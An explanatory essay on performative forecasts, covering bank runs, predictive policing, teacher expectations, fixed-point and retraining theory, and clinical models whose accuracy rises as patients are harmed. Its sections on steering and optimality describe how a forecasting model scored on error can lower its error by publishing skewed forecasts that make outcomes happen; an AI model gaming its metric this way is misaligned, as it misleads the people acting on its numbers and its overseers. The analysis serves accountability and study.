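# Accountability for errors in AI forecasts that change the behaviour they predict

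## How a forecast changes what it predicts

A performative forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Forecasts about people are often performative because people or institutions act on them. A lender that sees a low credit score charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A video site that predicts visitors will click on a video puts it where they are more likely to do so. A weather forecast, by contrast, doesn't affect whether it rains tomorrow. Machine-learning models now produce many performative forecasts, often with no person between the forecast and the action. The usual way to check a forecaster is to compare the forecasts with what happened, but that comparison is hard to interpret when the forecasts helped produce the outcomes.

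The collapse of IndyMac, a savings bank in Pasadena, California, is an example. In late June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer of New York wrote to bank regulators that IndyMac "could face a failure if prescriptive measures are not taken quickly", as the Los Angeles Times (2008) reported. The letter became public, and depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. The bank's regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (2008), closed IndyMac on July 11 and named the run that followed the letter as the immediate cause.

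The forecast came true in about two weeks. Whether Schumer deserves credit for it depends on what would have happened to IndyMac without the letter, which nobody observed. Schumer said the letter contained no new revelations and accused the government of "blaming the fire on the person who called 9-1-1", according to the Sun Journal (2008). His defence has some merit. The regulator's own director conceded that the bank was already in distress, and the Treasury's inspector general later faulted the agency for being too soft on it, as ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators* recounts. But a weak bank may survive if its depositors don't withdraw their money, and an analyst quoted by KPBS (2008) thought that Schumer's warning about a run had helped to cause one. Schumer's forecast was also conditional. If the regulators had acted quickly and saved the bank, the letter would have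 achieved its purpose.

### Private and public forecasts

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no influence on events, from public forecasts, which can alter them. Schumer's letter would have been a private forecast if he had kept it to himself. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, expresses the influence of a public forecast as a response function, R, which gives the outcome, or its probability, that results from publishing each possible forecast. If ŷ is the forecast and y is the outcome, then y = R(ŷ).

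Publishing an accurate forecast can make it wrong. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this year if a respected analyst publishes no forecast, and publishing a probability p changes that chance to R(p) = 0.10 + 0.6p. The analyst's private estimate of 10% is correct, but publishing it raises the chance to 16%. Publishing 50% raises the chance to 40%. Only a forecast of 25% is accurate once published. It is a fixed point, a forecast equal to the probability that results from publishing it.

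A forecast is self-fulfilling if people's use of it brings about the predicted outcome, and self-defeating if their use of it prevents that outcome. A traffic service's forecast of a clear road is self-defeating when it leads drivers to crowd onto that road. Medicine has both kinds, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) points out. A hospital that predicts a patient's early return may arrange follow-up care that prevents it, while a prediction of death may lead doctors to withdraw the treatment that was keeping the patient alive.

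In most real cases, a forecast changes the probability of an outcome without settling it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten coins favour Jones, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts a Jones victory on television, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Jones now loses only if all ten coins favour Smith, so the broadcast has raised Jones's chance of winning to 1,023 in 1,024. A definition that requires a forecast to make its outcome certain would still exclude this case. Kopec therefore counts a forecast as reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event.

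In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never produce valid economic forecasts, because an authoritative forecast would prompt activity that changed the result. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false view of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, answered Morgenstern with a mathematical argument that at least one forecast will come true after publication if the response function is continuous. Philosophers of science debated such forecasts until the 1970s, but Kopec complains that they then dropped the subject. Machine learning developed on the assumption that a model's predictions do not change the source of its data. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues founded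 the study of performative prediction by abandoning that assumption and letting the data depend on the model in use.

### How a forecast fulfils itself

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens 2023) breaks the process into four elements. First, someone must treat the forecast as credible, for reasons that may have little to do with evidence, such as the forecaster's reputation, other people's reliance on the forecast, or an office procedure that calls for one. Second, someone must use it. Third, the system it describes must be sensitive to that use. Fourth, the predicted outcome must occur as a result. On the regulator's account, IndyMac's failure had all four. Depositors believed a member of the Senate Banking Committee and withdrew their savings. A bank keeps only part of its deposits in cash, so it is very sensitive to withdrawals, and IndyMac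 closed because it was running out of money to pay depositors. Unlike Merton, King and Mertens do not require the forecast to start out false.

Using a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, or only how people measure that outcome. For example, a teacher who expects a pupil to do well may set harder exercises, which help the pupil learn more and earn higher marks, or may teach as usual and raise the pupil's marks only by grading essays generously.

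A forecast can be self-fulfilling by one measure of the outcome and self-defeating by another. Since 2011 many American cities have adopted predictive policing software, which forecasts where and when crime will be high. Commanders send extra patrols to the predicted hotspots, where the officers notice and record more offences, so recorded crime rises as predicted even if the residents behave exactly as before. But the extra officers might also deter offenders or drive them elsewhere, in which case a measure independent of the patrols, such as a household survey, would show less crime than the software predicted.

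King and Mertens also distinguish "transformative" forecasts, which change the outcome, from "operative" forecasts, which bring about an outcome that would have happened anyway. If a pupil succeeds only because a teacher expected success, the forecast was transformative. If the pupil would otherwise have found another motivation and succeeded, the forecast was operative. It still caused the success, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire that lightning would soon have started. If IndyMac was going to fail by the autumn anyway, Schumer's letter was operative, but it still made the bank fail sooner.

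In a single case, it can be close to impossible to tell whether a forecast caused an outcome or correctly predicted it. In 2013 Chicago police told a resident, Robert McDaniel, that he was more likely than 99.9% of the city's population to be shot or to have a shooting connected to him, according to H2O's *Chicago PD Predictive Policing*. The warning came from an algorithm that ranked people partly by their ties to known shooters and victims. Officers kept visiting McDaniel, neighbours thought he was an informer, and gunmen shot him on two occasions. Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, which draws on Matt Stroud's reporting for The Verge, blames the police attention, and the sequence of events makes that plausible. But somebody might have shot McDaniel even without the forecast, because he lived in a neighbourhood that had seen a tenth of the city's murders.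 Records can also identify people at high risk. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* describes a separate Chicago model, and almost 17% of the 500 people it ranked as highest risk were shot within 18 months. Measuring a forecast's effect requires a comparison with similar people about whom nobody made a forecast.

### The Oak School experiment

*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) reports an experiment that compared pupils with and without a favourable forecast. In 1965, Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, and Lenore Jacobson, a California school principal, gave the children of an elementary school, "Oak School", an ordinary intelligence test under an invented name. They told the teachers that it identified pupils who were about to improve rapidly, but they had picked those pupils, about a fifth of the school, at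 random. Any difference between the groups beyond chance therefore had to come from what the teachers had heard.

When the children took the test again, the 65 named pupils had gained 12.2 IQ points on average and the 255 others 8.4. Chance would produce a gap that large about 2 times in 100. Almost all of the advantage was in the first grade (15.4 points) and the second (9.5 points). Those grades held only 19 of the named pupils, a small sample for so famous a result. Rosenthal and Jacobson mention in a footnote that a repeat in two Midwestern schools found no advantage in total IQ.

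Critics added that young children's scores on written tests are erratic, and that the teachers, who knew the names, had given the final test and might have coached the favoured pupils. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, pooled 18 experiments and found a mean effect of 0.11 standard deviations, less than two points on a typical IQ scale. The effect was 0.32 in the four experiments where teachers heard the forecast before they had met their pupils, and about zero in the eight where they had known the pupils for more than two weeks. In one of those eight, 61% of the teachers said afterwards that the test information had not led them to expect any improvement. In King and Mertens's terms, the forecast failed at the first element. Coaching does not seem to explain the positive results, since experiments with little prior contact found an effect even when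 the testers did not know which children the teachers had heard about. Raudenbush is cautious on this point, however, because one experiment designed to test it found the opposite.

Estimates for academic outcomes more broadly vary more widely. *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary* (Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk, 2018) lists reviews with figures from 0.11 to 0.70 standard deviations. *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) concludes that the effects are real but typically small, and that teachers' expectations may match results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. However, *The powerful impact of teacher expectations* (Rubie-Davies and Hattie, 2025) reports large negative effects among teachers who readily believe stereotypes. The dependence on prior contact is probably the result that applies best to automated forecasts,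 because a lender looking at a stranger's credit score, like a teacher on the first day of term, has little other knowledge of the person.

### Scores and accountability

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a lender's model gives each of ten borrowers a 30% risk of default, and three default, the model is calibrated on those ten. It is still calibrated if one of the three defaulted only because the forecast led the lender to charge a higher interest rate.

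The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 for a borrower who defaults and 0.3² = 0.09 for one who repays. The average over the ten borrowers is 0.21.

A proper scoring rule is one under which stating one's true probability gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. The Brier score is proper. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. With q at 0.3, stating 0.3 gives 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25 and stating zero gives 0.30. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because with the same q, stating 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.42 and stating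 zero gives a better one of 0.30. The argument that the Brier score is proper depends on q being constant, but for a performative forecast q is R(p), which changes with p.

Holding a forecaster to account requires a standard for good forecasts, a measurement of how the actual forecasts compare with it, and someone who must answer for the errors and correct them. King and Mertens use an imaginary city to show how the measurement can fail. A software fault makes the police department's hotspot forecasts random, and nobody notices. One captain sends extra officers to the hotspots, and after a month the recorded crime matches the forecasts fairly well. Another captain uses the forecasts only to rotate officers through the hotspots, without changing the number on patrol, and finds that the forecasts are useless and has reason to complain. A third keeps officers away from the hotspots to spare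 them stress and also sees the forecasts fail, though good forecasts would have failed there too.

Kopec uses probability to explain why a forecast's success is no evidence for the theory behind it when publishing the forecast guarantees the event. Evidence favours a theory to the extent that the evidence is more probable if the theory is true than if it is false. A guaranteed event has probability 1 in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the event does not favour the theory.

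Somebody still has to answer for the result. The work is often divided between a forecaster, who makes the prediction or the model, and a deployer, who acts on it. In the imaginary city, the data scientists are the forecasters and the police are the deployers. King and Mertens observe that each group can regard the crime figures as something it merely expected.

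## What counts as a correct forecast

A weather forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance is right if the chance of rain really is 30%. A performative forecast has no single chance to match, because the chance depends on which forecast the forecaster publishes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast correct if it equals the chance that results from publishing it. A correct forecast is then a fixed point, where R(p) = p, like the analyst's 25% in the earlier example.

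The case for this standard is that people act on forecasts, and a depositor who relies on a figure that became wrong when it was published may make a bad decision. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) treats fixed points as a standard of honesty because a forecaster who publishes one still believes it after publication.

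### When a correct forecast exists

To show that a correct forecast exists, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon assumed continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The general proof uses a theorem from topology, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the intermediate value theorem from calculus is enough when the forecast is a single number.

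Let the forecast p and the outcome R(p) both lie between 0 and 1, and let g(p) = R(p) − p, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, so g(0) ≥ 0, and a forecast of 1 can't be too low, so g(1) ≤ 0. If R is continuous, g is too, and it must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1. At that p, R(p) = p and the forecast is exactly right.

The argument covers self-defeating forecasts as well as self-fulfilling ones. Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a fraction p of drivers will take a bridge, and a fraction 0.8 − 0.6p then take it. If the service forecasts 80%, 32% of drivers take the bridge, and if it forecasts 20%, 68% do. A forecast of 50% is correct, because 50% of drivers then take the bridge.

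Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a government orders social distancing if the forecast puts the chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak above 50%. The outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and a forecast of 50% or less leads to one. No single forecast can be correct, although separate forecasts for what happens with and without distancing could both be correct.

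Jumps like this one are common because institutions often use cut-offs. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 60% chance of graduating, and a pupil has a 70% chance with extra help and a 50% chance without it. If the forecast is below 60%, the counsellors help and the chance becomes 70%, but if it is 60% or more, the chance stays at 50%. No forecast for this pupil can be correct, because the extra help raises the pupil's chance from below the threshold to above it.

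Only downward jumps cause this problem. If a higher forecast never lowers the chance of the event, as in a bank run, Alfred Tarski's theorem guarantees a fixed point even where the response jumps. Downward jumps also tend to smooth out when many people decide separately. Suppose an agency forecasts the share of towns that will have an outbreak, and each town prevents its own outbreak if the forecast exceeds its threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a forecast of p prompts a share p of the towns to act and the remaining 1 − p have outbreaks, so a forecast of 50% is correct.

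Economists have disagreed about how widely the result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied public forecasts in a model of a whole market economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that at least one correct forecast exists "conceptually" in most self-defeating cases. The proof shows that there is a correct forecast but not what it is. To calculate one, the forecaster needs to know the response function, which hardly anyone does outside textbook examples.

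### Three correct forecasts for one bank

A response function can also have several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a certain bank, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability that results is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of those forecasts is correct once published. The bank has the same loans and cash in all three cases, but most depositors stay calm at 10% and empty the bank at 90%.

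These fixed points behave differently if the newspaper revises its forecast. Suppose that each time it publishes a probability, it learns from experience how likely a run then becomes, and publishes that figure next time. Starting from 50%, its forecasts fall to 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, reaching 11.6% after ten rounds. Starting from 70%, they rise to 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, reaching 88.0% after ten rounds. If the newspaper started at exactly 60%, its forecasts would stay there, but any small error would send them towards 10% or 90%.

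The slope of the response function, R, determines whether repeated revision moves a forecast towards a fixed point or away from it. Close to a fixed point, each revision multiplies the forecast's distance from it by roughly the slope of R at that point. The slope is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so the distance shrinks and these two fixed points attract nearby forecasts. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so the distance grows by more than a fifth each time and the fixed point repels them. If the slope is between −1 and 1 everywhere, and does not get arbitrarily close to either limit, there is only one fixed point and repeated revision always leads to it. In the earlier bank example the slope was a constant 0.6, so an analyst who began at 10% would publish 16%, then 19.6%, then 21.8%, and get ever closer to 25%.

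A newspaper that settles at 10% and one that settles at 90% are equally accurate by the Brier score, because a forecast p that is a fixed point has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both. Both newspapers are also calibrated. Over 100 such banks, about 10 would suffer runs under the first newspaper and about 90 under the second, as forecast. About 80 banks would suffer a run under the second newspaper that they would have escaped under the first, but neither newspaper's forecasting record shows this.

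Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the problem and want a forecaster that picks good fixed points over bad ones, where good ones exist. But calling the 10% forecast better requires a judgement that bank runs are bad, which the Brier score doesn't include. At 60%, the score is 0.24, so an auditor who relied on accuracy alone would rank a newspaper that causes runs at nine banks in ten well above one that causes them at six in ten.

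### Stable models and optimal models

A newspaper may publish a single forecast about one bank, but a lender's machine-learning model makes forecasts for thousands of applicants, and the lender judges it by its average error. The theory therefore needs a response function for whole models. Perdomo and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use. These data include people's outcomes and their characteristics, which can also change, for instance when applicants close credit cards to improve their scores.

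Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data D. The error that matters here is the model's error on the data that its own use produces, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

"Performative Prediction" defines two ways for a model to be good. A model is performatively stable if no alternative has lower error on the data that results from the model's use. It is performatively optimal if no alternative has lower performative risk, which is a model's expected error on the data that results from its own use. When the model only has to state one probability and a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score measures its error, a stable forecast is a fixed point, meaning that the event has the stated probability once the forecast is in use. For richer models, stability doesn't guarantee that the forecasts are correct. A lender restricted to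 simple formulas may have the best simple formula for its current borrowers and still misjudge many of them.

Stability is fairly easy to check. The lender collects data while its model is in use, trains a new model on them, and sees whether the new one does better. If not, the old one is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges what they believe. The lender can't tell from its data whether a different model would have led to different interest rates, fewer defaults and smaller errors.

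*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to confirm. It requires comparing the model with every other possible model, each on data that would exist only if someone used that model. A lender would have to try the alternatives on real borrowers, or have a reliable theory of how borrowers respond. Optimality is therefore a poor standard for an outside auditor, who usually has records from one model, or a few at most.

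### Learning and steering

Performative risk can fall for two reasons, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate by splitting it in two. Suppose model φ is now in use and its owner considers replacing it with model θ. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The expression before the bracket is the new model's error on current data. Reducing it is learning, in the usual sense of finding patterns in the world as it is. The bracket is how much the new model's error changes when its use changes the data. Making the bracket negative is steering, which lowers error by making the world easier to predict.

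An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference in numbers. A video site forecasts the probability p that a visitor will click on a video, and gives the video a better place on the page when p is higher, so visitors click with probability R(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. The stable forecast, which is also the fixed point, is 75%, and its expected Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. If the site raises its forecast to 83.3%, the score on existing data, where visitors click 75% of the time, worsens to 0.1944. But the better place on the page raises clicks to 76.7%. Clicks are then closer to certain and so easier to predict, and the score falls to 0.1833. The steering gain of 0.0111 outweighs the learning loss of 0.0069, so the site lowers its error by publishing a forecast that is too high.

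The optimal forecast for this video is 83.3%, because it has the lowest performative risk. It is not a fixed point, and retraining on its own data would move the site away from it. The effect is more dramatic in the bank-run example, where the optimal forecast is 100%. That forecast leads to a run with probability 94.6% and has an expected Brier score of 0.054, against 0.09 for the forecasts of 10% and 90%. A newspaper that minimised its performative risk would bring on the run and overstate its likelihood, so a forecaster paid by the Brier score has a reason to misreport.

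Optimality is therefore a strange standard for a forecaster, because it rewards lower error whatever the source. If the site's owner reports that forecasts have become more accurate, the owner may understand the visitors better, or the visitors may have become more predictable. Telling these apart requires data on how the new model would have done under the old model's conditions. The owner can usually get this data by testing the new model on existing records before switching to it.

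### When retraining leads to a stable model

Companies often retrain their models because the data keep shifting. If the model in use is causing the shift, retraining may never end. In each round, the company uses a model, collects the resulting data, and switches to the model with the lowest error on those data. In the 2020 paper, Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process does end under three assumptions.

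One assumption is strong convexity, which means that the error, plotted against the model's settings, forms a bowl that curves upwards everywhere by at least an amount γ. If the bowl is steep, small changes in the data can't move its lowest point far.

The next assumption, smoothness, limits how much a change in the data can affect training. The gradient of the error shows which way and how strongly the settings need to change. If a data point moves by some distance, the gradient can change by at most β times that distance.

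The remaining assumption limits how much people respond to a change in the company's settings. If the settings change by some distance, the data must shift by at most ε times that distance. The constant ε, called the sensitivity, is zero when the forecast has no influence. The paper measures the shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn the old data into the new.

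If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to the only stable model. When the settings of two versions of the model differ by a distance d, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients computed from those data differ by at most βεd. If the loss function has curvature γ, a gradient difference of that size moves its minimum by at most βεd/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two versions by at most εβ/γ. This factor is less than 1 when ε is less than γ/β, so the versions converge to a single point. With a factor of one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model to about a thousandth of what it was.

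For a single probability and the Brier score, β and γ are both 2, and the sensitivity is the steepest slope of the response function. The condition then reduces to the one given earlier, that the slope's absolute value stays below 1. The bank with a constant slope of 0.6 meets this condition. The newspaper's bank does not, because its response function is too steep around 60%, and it has three stable forecasts instead of one.

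Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these assumptions is dropped. If the error plots as a sloping straight line instead of a bowl, the best setting is always at one end of the permitted range, and retraining can jump from end to end forever, however weakly the forecasts influence people. With a threshold response like the government's in the Covid-19 example, a forecaster who retrains on the latest result publishes 100%, then 0%, then 100% again. The forecast with the lowest performative risk in that case is 50%, which always misses by 50 percentage points and so has a Brier score of 0.25.

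When the assumptions hold and the error changes at a rate of at most L as a data point moves, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ. A lender whose borrowers hardly respond to its forecasts can therefore retrain and ignore the difference between the two. The guarantee is weakest when people respond strongly, which is also when accountability matters most.

The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same data, no matter when the company uses it or what it used before. This is a large simplification for credit or banking, where a borrower who defaulted last year because of a high interest rate doesn't become a safe risk when the lender switches to a model that sets lower rates. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that other researchers have extended the theory to relax this assumption.

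### Calibrated forecasts that carry no information

The retraining theorem does not apply to the school with a 60% cut-off, because the response jumps there. In 2025, Perdomo proved that a forecaster can still find calibrated forecasts for any response function. The result requires that outcomes lie within known limits and that forecasts, though they may change people's outcomes, do not change the characteristics they are based on. It also covers multicalibration, which requires calibration within many groups of people as well as overall.

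The method treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. Algorithms that stay calibrated even in this game have existed for decades, and they also work for a population that merely reacts to forecasts. One of them, K29, adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar people and similar forecasts, and looks for a new forecast at which the weighted errors cancel out. After n rounds the forecaster has n forecasting rules, and then picks one at random for each new person. The remaining calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. This is the same rate as in ordinary machine learning, where forecasts don't influence outcomes. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had shown only that a correct forecast exists, and Perdomo shows how to find a calibrated one without knowing the response function.

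Choosing between two forecasts at random gets round the missing fixed point. For the pupil whose chance of graduating is 70% with help and 50% without it, the school could forecast 59.9% half the time and 60% the other half. Over many such pupils, half get help, 60% graduate, and the average forecast is very nearly 60%. But 70% of the pupils with a forecast of 59.9% will graduate, so the forecasts pass only those tests that treat 59.9% and 60% as practically the same number. It is also odd that a school can give help to one of two identical pupils on the toss of a coin and then show that its forecasts are calibrated.

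Perdomo's other, less encouraging result is that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. Suppose that R(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 50%, and R(p) = p − 0.01 for forecasts above 50%. The event's probability is always one percentage point away from the forecast, so there is no fixed point. The calibrated solution is to mix forecasts of 50% with forecasts just above 50%. Half the events happen, as predicted, but the forecasts explain none of the variation because they are the same for events that happen as for events that don't. Their expected Brier score is about 0.25, which is about the worst possible score in this example, while a forecast of 0% or 100% would score 0.01.

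A model can thus pass every reasonable test of calibration and still have the highest possible performative risk. Perdomo proves that multicalibrated forecasts of yes-or-no events are stable under squared error, so the model is also stable. On data where half the events happen for no discernible reason, no other model does better.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster in such a setting has to influence outcomes as well as match them. That follows if accuracy is the goal, but the example's two optimal forecasts, 0% and 100%, score equally well. If the event is a pupil dropping out of school, forecasting 0% keeps nearly every pupil in school, while forecasting 100% drives nearly all of them out. To allow for this, Perdomo suggests that the measure of error could reward good outcomes directly, though it would then no longer measure accuracy alone.

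### Accurate models that harm patients

The same problem arises in medicine, where it can lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict a patient's outcome to guide treatment. Hospitals commonly judge such models by discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to patients who have the outcome than to patients who don't. The usual measure is the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

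Their main example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A cancer centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease, to relieve symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them low probabilities of survival and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now withholds the treatment from the patients it would help and continues it for those it does not.

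Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. Before the model is introduced, the patients with fast-growing tumours receive radiotherapy, overall survival is 50%, and the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards they no longer receive it, so overall survival falls to 40%, but the AUC rises to 0.71. The extra deaths are all among patients the model had predicted would die, so it appears better at distinguishing survivors from those who die.

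A model's accuracy score can also fall because the model helps patients. Suppose doctors give a preventive drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drug cuts that group's risk from 40% to 30%, while an equally large low-risk group stays at 10%, the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.66. A hospital that withdrew models when their AUC fell would withdraw one that helps prevent heart attacks.

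In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose after deployment, sometimes by more than 0.1, in ordinary conditions without extreme treatment effects. Doctors already follow the practice that worries the researchers, using prognostic scores such as the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook. The researchers also criticise American and European regulators, whose plans for monitoring medical AI centre on predictive performance.

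A calibration check would have exposed the problem in the radiotherapy case. The model predicted from past records that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and after deployment only 20% did. But a model also fails this check when it does good, as it would in the heart case, where patients' risk fell below the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed outcomes. In their setting, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. If the same prediction matches a group's survival rate under both policies, the rate hasn't changed, so either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect on survival. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

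The mathematics is sound, but "useless" goes too far. If radiotherapy did nothing for a group of patients, and the model led the centre to stop giving it to them, their survival would stay the same and the model would remain calibrated. The patients would also be spared the side effects, which was the reason for the policy. The theorem concerns only the outcome that the model predicts, and a treatment can matter for other reasons. Its setting is also narrow, as the article acknowledges, with a single yes-or-no characteristic and the same policy for everyone beforehand. The theorem also concerns averages, so a new policy could save some patients in a group and kill an equal number of others while the model stayed calibrated.

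Even with those limits, the result undermines hospitals' common habit of checking a model's calibration each year and taking no change as good news. If the model was meant to save lives, unchanged calibration suggests that it isn't saving any. Van Amsterdam and colleagues want hospitals to track treatment decisions and patient outcomes instead, preferably by giving the model to a random selection of caregivers.

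### Judging a forecast by its purpose

If accuracy can't separate a helpful forecast from a harmful one, we can instead ask what the forecast was for. Van Basshuysen (2023), in *Austinian model evaluation*, develops this standard from the philosopher J. L. Austin's observation that people use speech to do things as well as to describe them. Someone who says "I apologise" is apologising. The utterance is neither true nor false, but it can succeed or fail, and Austin called a successful one "happy" or felicitous. Van Basshuysen applies this idea to scientific models and argues that if a model's purpose is to change the world, we should judge it by whether its use has achieved that change.

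The argument draws on the philosopher Wendy Parker's view that a model's quality depends on whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Van Basshuysen adds that influencing behaviour is an accepted purpose of models in at least one science. Economists who work on mechanism design write rules for auctions, for assigning pupils to schools and for matching organ donors with patients. They model how people would behave under certain rules, then institute those rules so that people come to behave as the model describes. They judge a design case by case. Some European countries copied Britain's successful auction of mobile-phone spectrum without enough attention to local differences, and their auctions failed.

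Van Basshuysen argues that a prediction can be true even when using the model achieved nothing. This answers the objection that the standard is still accuracy, since the economists predicted what their rules would do and were right or wrong. In the example, modellers predict that financial incentives will raise vaccination uptake to a critical level, the government pays the incentives, and uptake reaches that level, but people would have got vaccinated anyway to protect their families. Requiring a correct explanation as well doesn't rescue the objection. People might have come for the money only because the payments had crowded out their concern for others, and uptake would have been the same without any payment. The prediction and the explanation would then both be true, but the policy would still have made no difference.

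A forecast can also achieve its purpose by being wrong. A worst-case projection of an epidemic may frighten people into keeping their distance, which prevents the worst case. That projection was incorrect by the fixed-point standard, but it may have served its purpose better than any other forecast of the epidemic. Conversely, a model's correct prediction that a bank will fail has what van Basshuysen calls an adverse side effect if it starts a run on the bank.

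The purpose standard gives sensible answers in cases that are difficult to judge by the other standards. If the newspaper's purpose is to inform depositors without causing avoidable runs, 10% is a better forecast than 90%. The radiotherapy model fails because the centre wanted to spare patients a useless treatment but denied them a useful one. The school's model succeeds if the pupils who receive help graduate more often, even though no forecast for them can be correct.

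Judging a forecast by whether its use achieved its purpose requires knowing what would have happened without it, and in the vaccination example nobody knew. Someone also has to state the purpose, preferably before the results are in. Van Basshuysen would look first to scientific practice and to the modellers, who know best what their models can do. This works better for an auction designer than for a company with an interest in the result. A video site that set out to increase clicks and did so would meet its own standard even if its visitors disliked the videos. People also disagree about whether influence is a legitimate purpose at all.

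Accuracy is still necessary under the purpose standard. Depositors, doctors and counsellors act on the numbers they receive, and a forecaster who skews those numbers to get a better result takes the decision away from them. A forecast can be judged on both accuracy and purpose, and it may meet one standard but fail the other.

| Standard | What it accepts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | Any forecast equal to the probability that results from publishing it | Which of several fixed points is better; what to publish when there is none |
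| Calibration | Forecasts that match frequencies, even frequencies they helped to produce | Whether the forecasts tell cases apart; whether their use did harm |
| Discrimination (AUC) | A model that ranks people with the outcome above people without it | Harm that widens the gap between the groups |
| Performative stability | A model that no alternative beats on the data its own use produces | Better models whose use would produce different data |
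| Performative optimality | The model with the lowest error once in use | Whether the low error came from learning or steering; whether the outcomes are good |
| Purpose | A forecast whose use brought about the intended change | Whether the forecast was accurate; whether the purpose was a good one |

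## Judging a forecast after people have acted on it

People often act on a forecast to change the outcome, and the outcome then stops being a fair test of the forecast. Suppose a model gives each of 100 pupils a 40% risk of dropping out of school. The school can support only 80 of them and picks the 80 by lottery. Of the 20 pupils without support, 8 drop out, which matches the 40% forecast. Of the 80 with support, 16 drop out. The dropout rate across all 100 pupils is therefore 24%, which makes the forecast look 16 percentage points too high.

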